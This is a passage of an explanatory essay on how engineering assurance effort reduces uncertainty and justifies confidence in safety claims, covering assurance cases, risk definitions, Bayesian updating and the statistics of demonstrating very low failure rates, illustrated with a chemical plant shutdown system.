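# How assurance effort reduces uncertainty and justifies confidence in safety claims

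## What do assurance, justified confidence and epistemic uncertainty mean?

In engineering, assurance means the grounds for confidence that a system will behave as its makers claim. The claim is often about safety, but it can also be about security, reliability or fairness. Railway regulators, airline passengers and families living beside chemical plants depend on machinery they cannot fully check, so the engineers who design, test and review it have to give them reasons to rely on it. Assurance effort is the work of producing and checking those reasons.

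Engineering communities use the word "assurance" in different ways. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), the second edition of an international vocabulary standard, defines it as "grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved". Under this definition, assurance always concerns a particular claim, so nobody can assure a system in general. It also requires grounds that justify people's confidence, so their feeling confident is not enough.

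### Claims, evidence and argument

Suppose a chemical plant has an automatic shutdown system. Sensors measure the pressure in a reactor, and software closes the feed valves when the pressure passes a limit. Each time the system needs to act is called a demand. The builder claims that the system fails, on average, at most once in 1,000 demands, which reliability engineers would call a probability of failure on demand of no more than 0.001.

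A claim is a true-or-false statement about a property of the system. ISO/IEC/IEEE allow a claim to set limits on the property's value, the uncertainty about that value, how long the claim applies and the conditions under which it applies. For the shutdown system, the property is the probability of failure on demand, and the limit on its value is one in 1,000. The builder would have to add conditions, such as yearly recalibration of the sensors, and a period, such as the ten years before the plant replaces its control equipment. The statement "The shutdown system is safe" specifies none of these things and is too vague to check.

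Evidence is the data that an argument for the claim refers to, such as the results of tests, inspections, simulations and audits. Suppose the builder's engineers simulate several thousand pressure surges and the system responds correctly to every one. The log of those runs is evidence of how the system behaves on a test bench, but the claim is about how it behaves in a reactor. The argument is the reasoning that connects the test results to that claim. It is valid if the claim must be true whenever the premises are true, and sound if the premises are also true. An argument with a false premise can still be valid and appear flawless.

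Many steps in such an argument hold only under certain conditions, which are stated in side claims. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) treats side claims as extra justification or assumptions that support a step. One side claim for the shutdown system is that the simulated surges resemble those the reactor will produce. Another is that the engineers tested the same software version that the plant runs. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires a side claim to justify any method used to calculate a level of confidence in an argument.

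A defeater is a specific doubt that would overturn a claim or a step in the argument if it were true. Rushby (2017), in *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, compares it with a hazard, because a defeater could make the argument go wrong as a hazard could make the system go wrong. Two defeaters for a test log are "the plant installed an update after the tests" and "the simulator sends cleaner signals than real sensors do". *Assurance 2.0* (2020) sets out a method in which the finished argument records the defeaters that its writers have answered. The method also requires evidence to distinguish the claim from its negation, so even a long test log does not meet this requirement if it would look just as good with faulty software.

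An assurance case is a structured argument, including its claims, evidence and assumptions, that outsiders can audit. When the main claim is about safety, engineers call it a safety case. In a small example from Rushby, the top claim is that a system is correct. A subclaim that the testing was adequate supports it, based on the test results and an account of how the engineers chose the tests. A version control record also supports the top claim directly, by confirming that the engineers tested the software now in service. Real cases are much larger, since testing alone can need dozens of items of evidence.

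### Risk and the two kinds of uncertainty

Nobody would put this much effort into assuring a shutdown system if its failure did no harm. The *Society for Risk Analysis Glossary* (Aven, Ben-Haim and colleagues, 2018) lists seven acceptable definitions of risk, including "the consequences of the activity and associated uncertainties". ISO/IEC/IEEE define it as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". In both definitions, risk combines what could happen with uncertainty about whether it will.

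The consequences for every stakeholder count, meaning anyone the system's behaviour affects. *Building Confidence* (Haugen, 2025) includes bystanders who gain nothing from the system, such as the family living beside the plant. Haugen is a researcher at DNV, which sells assurance services and so has an interest in the demand for them. His distinctions are conceptual and he offers no data for them, so they depend on his reasoning alone.

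A probability alone does not fully describe a risk. One risk description that Aven and colleagues accept has three components: the specified consequences, a measure of the uncertainty about them (typically a probability), and the background knowledge behind both, including a judgement of how strong that knowledge is. Strength of knowledge is how well the data, models, assumptions and reasoning behind a judgement support it. An analyst who uses years of plant records to put the shutdown system's probability of failure at one in 1,000 has stronger knowledge behind that figure than an analyst who picks it by intuition.

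The shutdown system has a lot of both epistemic and aleatory uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more knowledge can in principle reduce it. Aleatory uncertainty is variation in the world itself. For example, some of a thousand sensors of one make will fail this year, but we couldn't predict which ones even with perfect statistics on that make.

| Open question | Kind of uncertainty | What would change it |
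|---|---|---|
| Does a pressure sensor fail today? | Aleatory | Better sensors, which fail less often |
| Is the next pressure surge fast or slow? | Aleatory | A different way of running the reactor |
| How often do sensors of this make fail? | Epistemic | Failure records from many plants |
| Does the software contain a fault? | Epistemic | Code review, analysis and testing |
| Do the test conditions match real use? | Epistemic | A comparison of simulated surges with plant data |
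| Is the pressure limit the right one? | Epistemic | Study of the reactor and its chemistry |

Sensor failure involves both kinds of uncertainty. Which sensor fails on which day is variation, but analysts generally do not know the long-run failure rate and have to estimate it. A software fault, by contrast, is present every day, but a demand that triggers it may or may not occur. ISO/IEC/IEEE call the resulting failure systematic because it recurs whenever the same conditions do.

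A fault can also lie outside the code. Code that correctly implements a specification with the wrong pressure limit could still let the reactor burst. For Rushby, a system is fault-free if its requirements capture what the customer intends, its assumptions describe the world correctly, its specification meets the requirements, and its implementation meets the specification.

Rushby then puts both kinds of uncertainty into one equation. The chance that a system fails on a randomly selected demand is a sum of two products. One is the chance that it fails if fault-free, times the chance that it is fault-free. The other is the chance that it fails if faulty, times the chance that it is faulty. On his definitions a fault-free system does not fail, so the fault-free product is zero, which leaves:

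probability of failure on demand = P(fails | faulty) × (1 − P(fault-free))

P(fails | faulty) reflects variation among demands, while P(fault-free) is a degree of belief about a fixed fact, whether the system is free of faults. According to Rushby, the regulators of early nuclear protection systems seem to have presumed a fault, which sets P(fault-free) at zero, and to have asked for extensive random testing to show that P(fails | faulty) was below 0.001. Had they accepted that a modest assurance effort justified a P(fault-free) of 0.9, much cheaper tests showing that P(fails | faulty) was below 0.01 would have supported the same result. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) cites a theory of this type, which links fault-freeness to reliability, as one way an assurance case can handle both uncertainties.

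The equation gives an average probability of failure, but the plant has one shutdown system, whose software either contains a fault or does not. Suppose P(fault-free) is 0.9 and P(fails | faulty) is exactly 0.01, ignoring the sensors. The system then either never fails or fails once in 100 demands, which is ten times the claimed limit. The average is one in 1,000, which equals the limit, but confidence in the claim, meaning the judged probability that it is true, is only 90 per cent, leaving 10 per cent doubt. Chance variation among individual sensors evens out over many demands, whereas a software fault is present at every demand until someone removes it. Rushby acknowledges that he is simplifying here, since a full treatment has to justify assessing the two factors separately.

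### System risk and assurance risk

Haugen distinguishes system risk from assurance risk. System risk is the risk of harm from operating the system, for example when the pressure rises, the shutdown fails and people get hurt. Assurance risk is the risk of making a wrong decision because of weak or inaccurate knowledge. A manager who accepts the one-in-1,000 claim when the true figure is one in 50 runs the reactor with protection that is twenty times more likely to fail than she thinks. A regulator who rejects the claim when it is true also makes a wrong decision, and may leave an older, less reliable system in service.

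Assurance effort changes what people know about a system. Reading a plant's source code, for example, doesn't change how often the plant fails to shut down when it should, whereas fitting better sensors does. Haugen writes that stronger knowledge reduces risk, which is true if risk is defined to include people's uncertainty. But the physical danger to people near the plant doesn't change until someone acts on the findings, by repairing a fault or keeping the reactor off.

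Assurance effort can be worthwhile even when it finds nothing to repair. Suppose the engineers' best estimate is one failure in 2,000 demands both before and after a year of testing, but after the year they can rule out a failure rate as high as one in 200. The manager then has a better basis for her decision. ISO/IEC/IEEE say more generally that reducing the uncertainty about a value can often be cost-effective even if the value doesn't change.

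### Confidence, trust and justification

Haugen distinguishes confidence from trust, near-synonyms in everyday speech, by what it takes to deserve each. A system, or the people responsible for it, can merit confidence by demonstrating adequate capability. Trust concerns intentions, and a responsible agent earns it over time by keeping to sound ethical principles. The shutdown system has no intentions, so it can merit confidence but not trust. However, a regulator who reads the test log is trusting the system's builder not to have deleted the failed runs.

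People can also become confident too easily. Haugen, drawing on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, notes that confidence may be a feeling that reflects how coherent the information is and how easily the mind processes it. A fluent safety report can produce that feeling even if the reader hasn't checked any of it.

The feeling may even be right. Rushby retells an example from the philosopher Bertrand Russell. Alice sees a clock that reads two o'clock and correctly believes that it is two o'clock, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. She has a reason for her true belief, but the same reason would have misled her an hour later.

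Engineers can end up in Alice's position. Suppose they accept the one-in-1,000 claim based on the test log, but the plant has since installed an untested update. If the update happens to contain no fault, they are confident and correct, but they would have been just as confident if it had contained one. Rushby's remedy is indefeasible justification, which is so thorough that nobody can imagine new evidence that would change the belief.

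A well-justified belief about what will happen can still be wrong. In *The Epistemology of Risk*, Lindaas and Bakken (2025) quote Terje Aven, who led the work on the risk glossary, as saying that analysts may have strong knowledge of a system and strong arguments that it will not fail in the coming year, yet cannot know for sure. Aven therefore treats knowledge as justified belief and drops the traditional requirement that the belief be true. Lindaas and Bakken object that this is circular, because the only reason left to prefer the best-justified belief is that it is the best justified. Their most promising solution is to give justification another goal, such as agreement with what people observe.

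Aven calls a belief justified when it comes from a reliable process, one that generally produces true beliefs. This brings truth back in as the purpose of the process. Lindaas and Bakken reject this definition because reliability is just one form of justification, but it fits assurance well. The claim about the shutdown system is true or false whatever anyone believes, but when making the decision, a manager can examine only the justification for it. A test log is worth paying for if claims backed by such logs turn out to be true more often than claims without them.

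## How does assurance effort reduce epistemic uncertainty, and when does it fail to?

Haugen describes how checking a system can give other people good reason to rely on it. Engineers verify that the system meets its specification and validate that the specification suits its users. The intensity and rigour of this work determine the quality, capability and coverage of the evidence. Evidence and sound reasoning together produce knowledge, which reduces epistemic uncertainty and so justifies more confidence. Any of these steps can fail, and even good work reduces uncertainty only on average.

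### From checking to knowing

Intensity covers the scope of the checking, how many artefacts (such as documents and code files) engineers examine, and how involved they are in each phase of the system's life. Rigour is how thoroughly they examine each item. More rigorous checking uses more formal techniques, which leave less room for contradictions. Haugen compares the work to a mesh, where more intensity makes the mesh finer and more rigour means looking more closely inside each opening. For the chemical plant's shutdown system, simulating pressure surges at 5,000 different speeds instead of 500 adds intensity. Proving mathematically that the valve-closing routine always finishes in time adds rigour, but a team could complete that proof without opening the file that holds the pressure limit.

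Coverage is the share of the system and its uses that the evidence bears on. The other properties are easier to see in Haugen's earlier paper about ships, *The Importance of Assuring Algorithm-based Verification Agents*. It takes three distinctions from the safety researchers Hawkins and Kelly: what a type of evidence can show, how good or relevant a particular item of that type is, and whether the process and tools behind it are trustworthy.

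More assurance effort does little to reduce uncertainty when it produces the wrong type of evidence. Surveyors inspect ships every year, and every five years they examine dismantled equipment in dry dock. This works well for a worn propeller shaft. But software doesn't wear out as a shaft does, and a local surveyor can hardly verify an update, so doubling the number of visits would add little to what anyone knows about the software. Evidence of the right type can still be untrustworthy. If one company builds both a navigation system and the algorithm that monitors it, the same biases may affect both, and the monitor could miss the same defects that the designers missed.

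Good evidence can still lead to a false belief if the reasoning is bad. *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) retells a story from the Second World War, when the US Army Air Force wanted to know where to add armour to its planes. Planes returning from combat had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines, which seemed to favour armouring the fuselage. The statistician Abraham Wald realised that the figures left out planes with heavy engine damage because those planes had not come back, and he recommended armouring the areas where the returning planes had fewer holes. Counting the holes in more returning planes, or counting them more carefully, would only have made the Air Force more confident in the wrong conclusion.

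Bloomfield and Rushby therefore want engineers to state separately what the evidence measures and what it means for the question at hand. For the shutdown system, the side claim connecting the two is that simulated surges resemble real ones.

The last step, from knowledge to confidence, has no formula. Haugen rejects any checklist that adds up to a score and wants experts to judge each project as a whole, guided by criteria of objectivity described in a later section. People also start with different beliefs, so the same evidence changes their beliefs by different amounts, and they don't all accept a claim at the same level of uncertainty.

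### Supporting a claim and trying to refute it

Haugen describes two ways engineers can reduce their uncertainty enough to accept a claim. They can strengthen the justification that it is true, or search harder for a justification that it is false and not find one. Sometimes only the search is possible. For example, testing can't prove that software is free of faults, because testers can rarely try every input. They look for faults instead, and become more confident as they keep finding none.

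A search that finds no faults is useful evidence of safety only if it would probably have found a fault that was there. A reviewer who skims the shutdown code for an hour and one who analyses it for a month may both report "no faults found", but a manager should give the second report much more weight.

Searching for faults also counters confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence of what we already believe. Haugen adds the tendency to fill gaps in our knowledge until the story seems complete. An engineer who wants to support the claim will probably simulate surges that the system was built to handle, while one who wants to refute it is more likely to ask what happens when two sensors freeze on the same night.

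Supporting evidence is still needed, because a search that finds nothing doesn't explain why the system should work, whereas an analysis of the design can. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that an assurance case can present these reasons but can't create them, so the designers must have built them into the system.

### Does stronger knowledge reduce risk?

Haugen also claims that stronger knowledge reduces epistemic uncertainty "and, thereby, the risk", but this is open to dispute. He acknowledges in a footnote that changes to the design or operating conditions also reduce risk, but he leaves them to risk management because assurance is about knowledge.

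API, the American oil and gas trade association, takes the opposite position in its method for planning inspections of pressurised equipment: "The inspection action itself does not reduce the risk". Measuring a corroding pipe, for example, does not change its thickness. API does accept that inspection reduces uncertainty about how much damage the equipment has.

Yet the engineering consultancy E2G, discussing the same method in *Uninspectable Risk*, writes that an inspection should reduce excessive risk to a tolerable level. E2G probably means the calculated risk. For example, if analysts have to allow for a pipe wall as thin as 3 millimetres and an inspector then finds that it is 8 millimetres thick, the calculated probability of a leak falls, although the pipe has not changed.

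Those who equate risk with frequency would agree with API. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) gives the example of a person who doesn't know whether grass snakes are poisonous. She is at no risk of being poisoned, because they aren't. Reading a book about snakes would end her uncertainty without changing her risk. On this view, the plant's risk falls only if someone repairs the shutdown system, limits its use or refuses to run the reactor.

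Aven (2010) defends defining risk as a combination of consequences and uncertainty, because a probability can hide how little people know. On this definition, ruling out a serious fault reduces the risk even though the equipment hasn't changed. There may also be no frequency to discover, because a frequency requires a large population of similar situations. Aven thinks it makes no sense to speak of a frequency for a terrorist attack.

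Ordinary language doesn't settle the dispute. *The constitutive element of probabilistic agency in risk* (Merkelsen, 2011) describes a related disagreement in which Aven and his colleague Renn treat risk as a social construct, while another scholar, Rosa, treats it as a fact about the world. Both sides claim to follow common usage.

But Aven's definition doesn't fully support Haugen's "thereby" either. Aven rejects the idea that risk is uncertainty alone, because the number of road deaths in a country varies little from year to year, so a country with thousands of deaths would count as low-risk. Similarly, an inspector who finds the reactor's feed valves stuck open has removed most of the uncertainty about the next pressure surge but has not made the plant less risky. So even on the uncertainty-based view, knowledge reduces risk only when the findings are reassuring. Aven also holds that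 the future is unknown no matter who assesses it, and distinguishes risk itself from analysts' description of it. It would be more exact to say that a reassuring inspection lowers the risk as analysts describe it.

The two views are useful for different questions. A manager who must decide tonight whether to run the reactor doesn't know the true failure rate, so she has to act on what people know and how well they know it. The family next door wants to know whether explosions have become rarer, which depends on the frequency. If a company counts each inspection as a reduction in risk, it could tell that family that the risk is steadily falling even if it has repaired nothing.

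In practice, engineers combine learning with action. *Managing assurance deficits*, from the University of York, uses the term "assurance deficit" for a gap in knowledge about a system and lists four responses: change the design or requirements, restrict how people use the system, gather more information, or accept the risk. Only the design changes and restrictions directly affect how often accidents happen, and information helps people choose among them. For instance, the plant could run the reactor at low pressure for its first year and lift the limit once the records show how the shutdown system behaves.

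### What a test result does to confidence

Probability theory gives a more precise account of how evidence changes confidence. Suppose the plant's engineers are 90 per cent confident that the shutdown system is safe, and they have a test that a safe system passes with probability 0.95. It isn't 1 because the simulator sometimes malfunctions. An unsafe system passes with probability 0.20. Bayes' rule gives the confidence they should have after a pass:

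P(safe | pass) = (0.90 × 0.95) / (0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.20) = 0.855 / 0.875 ≈ 0.977

After a failure, the same rule gives 0.045 / 0.125 = 0.36. The engineers should expect a pass with probability 0.875 and a failure with probability 0.125, so the average of the two possible confidences, weighted by how likely each is, is:

0.875 × 0.977 + 0.125 × 0.36 ≈ 0.90

This is the confidence the engineers started with, because the expected confidence after any test equals the confidence before it. If they expected the test to make them more confident on average, they would already have reason to be more confident now.

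A test that can only raise confidence therefore carries no information. If one result would raise confidence, another possible result must lower it, or the average confidence after the test would exceed the confidence before it. If the builder reruns every failed test until it passes and reports only the pass, safe and unsafe systems always produce the same report, and confidence should stay at 0.90. If the builder hides only half of the failures, safe systems produce a reported pass with probability 0.975 and unsafe ones with probability 0.60, so a reported pass justifies a confidence of about 0.94 instead of 0.977.

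The same averaging applies to the dispute about risk. In the earlier case, the system either never fails or fails once in 100 demands, and its average probability of failure on demand is 0.001. That average drops to about 0.00023 after a pass and rises to 0.0064 after a failure, but the mean of the two, weighted by how likely each result is, is still 0.001. So testing alone doesn't lower even the assessed probability of failure, on average. But if the manager refuses to run any system that fails the test, the chance that she puts an unsafe system into service falls from 10 per cent to 2 per cent. Whether this justifies the cost of the test and sometimes turning away a safe system depends on the stakes.

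### How strong is the evidence?

The engineers' final confidence of 0.977 depends on both the test and their starting point. To measure the test's contribution separately, Bloomfield and Rushby discuss confirmation measures, which express how far evidence supports a claim. The statistician I. J. Good developed one of them with Alan Turing while breaking codes in the Second World War:

Good's measure = log [P(evidence | claim true) / P(evidence | claim false)]

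The fraction inside the logarithm is the likelihood ratio. For a pass it is 0.95 / 0.20 = 4.75, so safe systems are 4.75 times as likely as unsafe ones to pass. For a failure it is 0.05 / 0.80 = 1/16, so unsafe systems are 16 times as likely as safe ones to fail, which makes a failure stronger evidence against safety than a pass is for it.

The likelihood ratio also makes updating simple. The engineers began with odds of 9 to 1 that the system was safe. Multiplying by 4.75 gives 42.75 to 1, or a probability of 0.977. Multiplying by one sixteenth instead gives 0.5625 to 1, or a probability of 0.36. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so independent pieces of evidence can be added up.

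A team can end up highly confident in a system's safety even if its evidence is weak. Suppose a second team starts at 0.97 and uses a poor test that safe systems pass with probability 0.95 and unsafe ones with probability 0.90. The likelihood ratio for a pass is only 1.06, so passing raises the team's confidence only to 0.972. This is close to the first team's 0.977, so a regulator who sees only the final figures can't tell which team had the stronger evidence.

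Other measures compare confidence before and after the evidence. The economist John Maynard Keynes used the logarithm of the ratio between the two, and the philosopher Ellery Eells used the difference. That difference is 0.077 for a pass in the first team's test and less than 0.002 for a pass in the second team's. Bloomfield and Rushby expect the various measures to agree when evidence is strong. They still see value in using several, because assessors have to think about a different question for each. To use Good's measure, for example, they have to ask how likely the evidence would be if the claim were false.

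However, strong evidence doesn't always justify high confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a medical test that detects every case of a disease but also gives a positive result for 10 per cent of healthy people. If 1 per cent of the population has the disease, a person who tests positive has only about a 9 per cent chance of having it. When asked for this probability, people answer 85 per cent on average. The likelihood ratio is 10, more than twice that of the shutdown test, but it multiplies odds of only 1 to 99. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that people answer too high because they judge how strongly the result supports the diagnosis rather than how probable the diagnosis is. An engineer who makes the same mistake about a novel, fault-prone system could put it into service too soon.

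Evidence that looks favourable can count against a claim, as Good showed with an example about ravens. Suppose we live in one of two worlds. The first has 100 black ravens, no other ravens and a million other birds. The second has 1,000 black ravens, one white raven and a million other birds. We pick a bird at random and it is a black raven. This is about ten times as likely in the second world, so it is evidence against the claim that all ravens are black. Engineers weighing evidence therefore have to consider what else could have produced it.

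The value of a second test depends on what the first has already shown. If the two results were independent among safe systems and among unsafe ones, a second pass would multiply the odds of safety by another 4.75 and raise confidence from 0.977 to 0.995. But an unsafe system that passed once may well pass a similar test again, because the test doesn't cover its fault. If unsafe systems that passed once pass again with probability 0.90, and safe ones with probability 0.98, the second pass raises confidence only to 0.979.

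Bloomfield and Rushby derive the general rule. After evidence E1, new evidence E2 multiplies the confidence in a claim C by:

P(E2 | C and E1) / P(E2 | E1)

This factor is large when someone who already knows E1 would expect E2 if the claim is true but be surprised by it if the claim is false. After a series of successful tests, another success would be unsurprising even if the claim were false, so it adds little. A different method, such as analysing the code without running it, could reveal faults that the tests would miss, so a clean result from it adds more.

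### Evidence can increase uncertainty

Haugen's claim that knowledge reduces uncertainty needs a similar qualification. One common measure of uncertainty about a quantity is its variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. The law of total variance relates the variance before an observation to the variance after it. If θ is the unknown quantity and X is the result of the test:

Var(θ) = E[Var(θ | X)] + Var(E[θ | X])

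The left-hand side is the variance before the test. The first term on the right is the variance the engineers expect to remain afterwards, and the second measures how much their best estimate is likely to move. Since the second term can't be negative, the expected remaining variance can't exceed the original, and it is smaller whenever the test could change the estimate. However, a single result can leave the engineers more uncertain than they were.

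In the pass/fail example, θ is 1 if the system is safe and 0 if it isn't, and the variance for a confidence p is p × (1 − p). The variance starts at 0.09. A pass reduces it to 0.022, while a failure raises it to 0.23, because confidence falls to 0.36, which is much closer to an even chance than 0.90. The weighted average is 0.048, so the engineers can expect the test to remove nearly half of the variance, even though one time in eight it will leave them less sure than before.

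The same thing happens with beliefs about a failure rate. Suppose an engineer's belief about how often the system fails follows a Beta(1, 99) distribution. Beta distributions are convenient because each failure adds one to the first number and each success adds one to the second. The mean is the first number divided by the sum of both, so her initial estimate is 1 in 100. She then observes a single demand.

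| What she observes | Probability of observing it | New belief | Mean failure rate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | – | Beta(1, 99) | 0.0100 | 0.0099 |
| Success | 0.99 | Beta(1, 100) | 0.0099 | 0.0098 |
| Failure | 0.01 | Beta(2, 99) | 0.0198 | 0.0138 |

A success barely changes the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance. A failure nearly doubles her estimate and raises the standard deviation by about 40 per cent, because a failure rate she had considered unlikely is now plausible. Averaged over both results, the variance falls by about 1 per cent.

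The engineer was too sure that the rate was low, and observing the failure corrected her overconfidence, so assurance did not fail here. Haugen allows for this when he writes that assurance produces knowledge to "decrease or establish" the uncertainty about a claim. A manager who expects every round of testing to reduce uncertainty may wrongly conclude that her engineers wasted their time, or encourage them to explain away the bad result.

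### Uncertainty that effort doesn't reach

These calculations cover only the possibilities that people have thought of. The estimate that unsafe systems pass the test with probability 0.20 presumably came from considering familiar kinds of fault. Suppose half of the unsafe systems have a kind of fault that nobody has imagined and that the test never detects. A pass then justifies confidence of about 0.93 instead of 0.977. The engineers couldn't notice the error from the test results, and repeating the test wouldn't expose the hidden faults.

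Aven imagines a risk analyst in the offshore oil industry in the 1970s who estimates a 1 per cent probability that a diver will develop health problems from diving over the next 30 years. The estimate would have seemed reasonable because there were no strong signs of danger at the time, but many divers went on to suffer severe health problems. People didn't understand what diving did to the body, and the 1 per cent figure didn't reflect that lack of understanding. Aven (2016), in *Risk assessment and risk management*, also notes that even extensive testing and detailed study can't exclude very rare failures that appear 25 years later.

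Testing sometimes misses problems that appear only in use. Before carmakers introduced airbags on a large scale around 1990, engineers simulated many kinds of crash with dummies representing different bodies, including those of infants and pregnant women, and adjusted the design in response. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the airbags still caused a considerable number of injuries, most of them minor, and engineers substantially reduced these only by studying real accidents.

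People also knowingly leave some doubts unresolved. Every justification rests on premises that someone could ask the engineers to justify in turn, and Haugen accepts that they have to stop somewhere. They often stop at compliance with an industry standard, which is reasonable if the standard reflects long experience and much less so if the technology is new. Technical limits, ethical concerns and a lack of data can also prevent further study.

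Replacing an assumption with a probability still leaves an analysis dependent on assumptions. Aven describes an investment analysis that assumes an oil price of 100 dollars a barrel. The analysts could use a range of prices instead, but they would have to base the range on other assumptions, such as that future prices will resemble past ones.

Bloomfield and Rushby call the remaining doubts "residual doubts". For example, a system might be designed to tolerate two simultaneous faults, with good evidence that this is enough for any expected mission, yet three faults could still occur. Bloomfield and Rushby ask engineers to estimate the likelihood and consequences of such events, decide consciously whether to accept the risk, and record the decision in the assurance case.

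That approach can't deal with hazards that nobody has identified. For those, engineers rely on protection that works whatever the cause. They replace flammable materials with ones that don't burn, build bridges to carry two or three times the expected load, and install several barriers in case one fails. The barriers have to be independent. Three safety valves that each fail once in 1,000 demands don't give a one-in-a-billion chance of total failure if they're in the same building, because one fire could destroy all three. A mechanical relief valve on the reactor could protect the plant from a software fault that no reviewer had imagined, as long as the same fire or maintenance error can't disable both the valve and the shutdown system.

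## How much confidence can testing and operating experience give?

Engineers can support a numerical claim, such as the shutdown system's limit of one failure in 1,000 demands, by running many demands without a failure. The number of demands needed is manageable for that claim, but it grows in proportion to the reliability claimed, and nobody could run enough for an aircraft's flight controls. Engineers who need claims that strong combine test results with earlier reasons to think the system has no faults, and often start with limited use.

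### Counting demands without a failure

If a system fails on each demand with probability p, it survives one demand with probability 1 − p and n independent demands with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A system that fails once in 1,000 demands would survive 100 of them about 90 per cent of the time, so 100 successes barely distinguish it from a better one. The engineers need a run long enough that a system this unreliable would probably have failed along the way. They choose α, the chance they will accept that it survives by luck, and solve for n:

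(1 − p)ⁿ = α

n = ln(α) / ln(1 − p)

Statisticians call 1 − α the statistical confidence. At 95 per cent confidence, α is 0.05. For a claim of one in 1,000, the formula then gives −2.9957 / −0.0010005, which rounds up to 2,995 demands.

| Claimed limit on failures | Demands at 95% confidence | Demands at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

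To claim with 95 per cent confidence that a system's probability of failure on demand is below a small value p, testers need about 3/p demands without a failure. Claiming ten times the reliability takes ten times as many demands, but raising confidence from 95 to 99 per cent takes only about 50 per cent more.

This test rejects many systems that meet the claim. A system that fails once in 2,000 demands fails half as often as the builder claims, but it has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 2,995 demands without failure. To have a 95 per cent chance of passing, it would have to fail no more than about once in 58,000 demands. The engineers could plan to allow one failure, which raises the number of demands to about 4,740. But they would probably repair the fault that caused the failure, and would then have a different system to test.

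### What has to be true of the tests

The formula treats the demands as independent. If the engineers replay 100 recorded surges thirty times each, and the software always responds to the same surge in the same way, the 3,000 runs contain only 100 separate tests, which support a limit of about one failure in 34 demands. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) gives a method for assessors who are unsure about independence. They state how much confidence they have in independence and in positive or negative correlation, and a theorem gives the lowest confidence in the claim that fits those beliefs.

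The simulator also has to produce each kind of surge about as often as the reactor does. If fast surges make up a fifth of real demands but rarely occur in the tests, the engineers learn little about the demands most likely to make the system fail.

The system has to stay the same throughout, so if someone corrects a fault after demand 2,000, the count for the corrected version starts at zero. The engineers also have to notice every failure. If their equipment misses half of the late valve closures, 2,995 apparent successes support a limit of only one in 500.

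### Statistical confidence is not the probability that the claim is true

A 95 per cent statistical confidence means that a system that fails as often as the claimed limit, or more often, would get through the whole test without failing at most 5 per cent of the time. The probability that the claim is true is a different figure, because it also depends on how much confidence there was in the claim before the test.

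Suppose a manager thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the shutdown software has no faults and a 90 per cent chance that it fails slightly more than once in 1,000 demands. After 2,995 successes, her confidence in the claim should be:

0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05) ≈ 0.69

If she had started with 90 per cent confidence instead, she would end with more than 99 per cent. The test and its statistical confidence are the same in both cases.

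The two numbers are nearly equal if she starts from a uniform prior, which treats every failure probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely. But someone with that prior expects the untested system to fail on half of all demands, which is an odd thing to believe about equipment that competent engineers designed to work.

### Very rare failures

For a system that runs continuously, engineers count failures per hour. If the failure rate is a constant λ, the system survives t hours with probability e^(−λt). Setting this equal to α, which is 0.05 for 95 per cent confidence, gives t = −ln(α)/λ. Supporting a claim of one failure in a billion hours at that confidence therefore takes about three billion failure-free hours. That is about 342,000 years for one copy, or 342 years for a thousand copies running at once.

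In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Testing 10 copies would take about 114,000 years on average to produce a single failure, and testing 10,000 copies would still take 114 years.

Butler and Finelli also examined reliability growth models, which analysts use to predict a program's failure rate from its improvement as programmers remove bugs. In one experiment, a program's chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. They extended that trend, assuming ten inputs a second, and calculated that the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target. Finding the last bug would take about 340,000 years. Across the six programs in the experiment, the time to find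 the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

Another hope was that separate teams could write several versions of a program, and the working versions would outvote one that failed. The versions, like backup safety valves, would have to fail independently, but Butler and Finelli argue that no experiment can confirm this at such low failure rates.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion about testing in 1993. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood writes that assessors can scientifically justify only "relatively modest" levels of reliability. The international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends probabilistic testing but, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, also notes that extremely high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

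The chemical plant's shutdown system needs less testing because it rarely has to act. If the reactor produces one dangerous surge a year, a failure probability of 0.001 per demand means one missed shutdown per 1,000 years on average. At a minute per simulated surge, the engineers could run 2,995 demands in about fifty hours. Butler and Finelli's calculations show the same effect. At a tenth of a second per test, a system that receives ten inputs a second needs over a million years of testing to meet their target, while one that receives a single input a month needs 16 days. However, they considered such slow systems outside the class of real-time systems that concerned them.

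Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* that regulators expect no catastrophic failure in the lifetime of all aircraft of one type, which may mean a billion flights. This implies a failure rate of about one in a billion hours. They add that after n failure-free hours, and with no other information, the chance of another n hours without failure is only about 50 per cent. A uniform prior on the probability of failure per demand gives the same result, because the chance of m more successes after n successful demands is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1), which is close to one half when m equals n.

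Yet airliners have a good safety record. Bloomfield and Rushby's explanation is that makers and regulators do have other information, because even before the final tests begin they have good reason to think the software contains few or no critical faults.

### Adding prior confidence in fault-freeness

Conservative Bayesian inference combines such prior confidence with test results. The assessor commits only to beliefs she can defend and assumes the worst case for everything else.

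Suppose the plant's engineers are 90 per cent confident that the shutdown software is free of faults. They have no view about how often it would fail if it had one. Call the prior confidence θ and the unknown failure probability of a faulty system x. By Bayes' rule, after n demands without failure the chance of failure on the next demand is:

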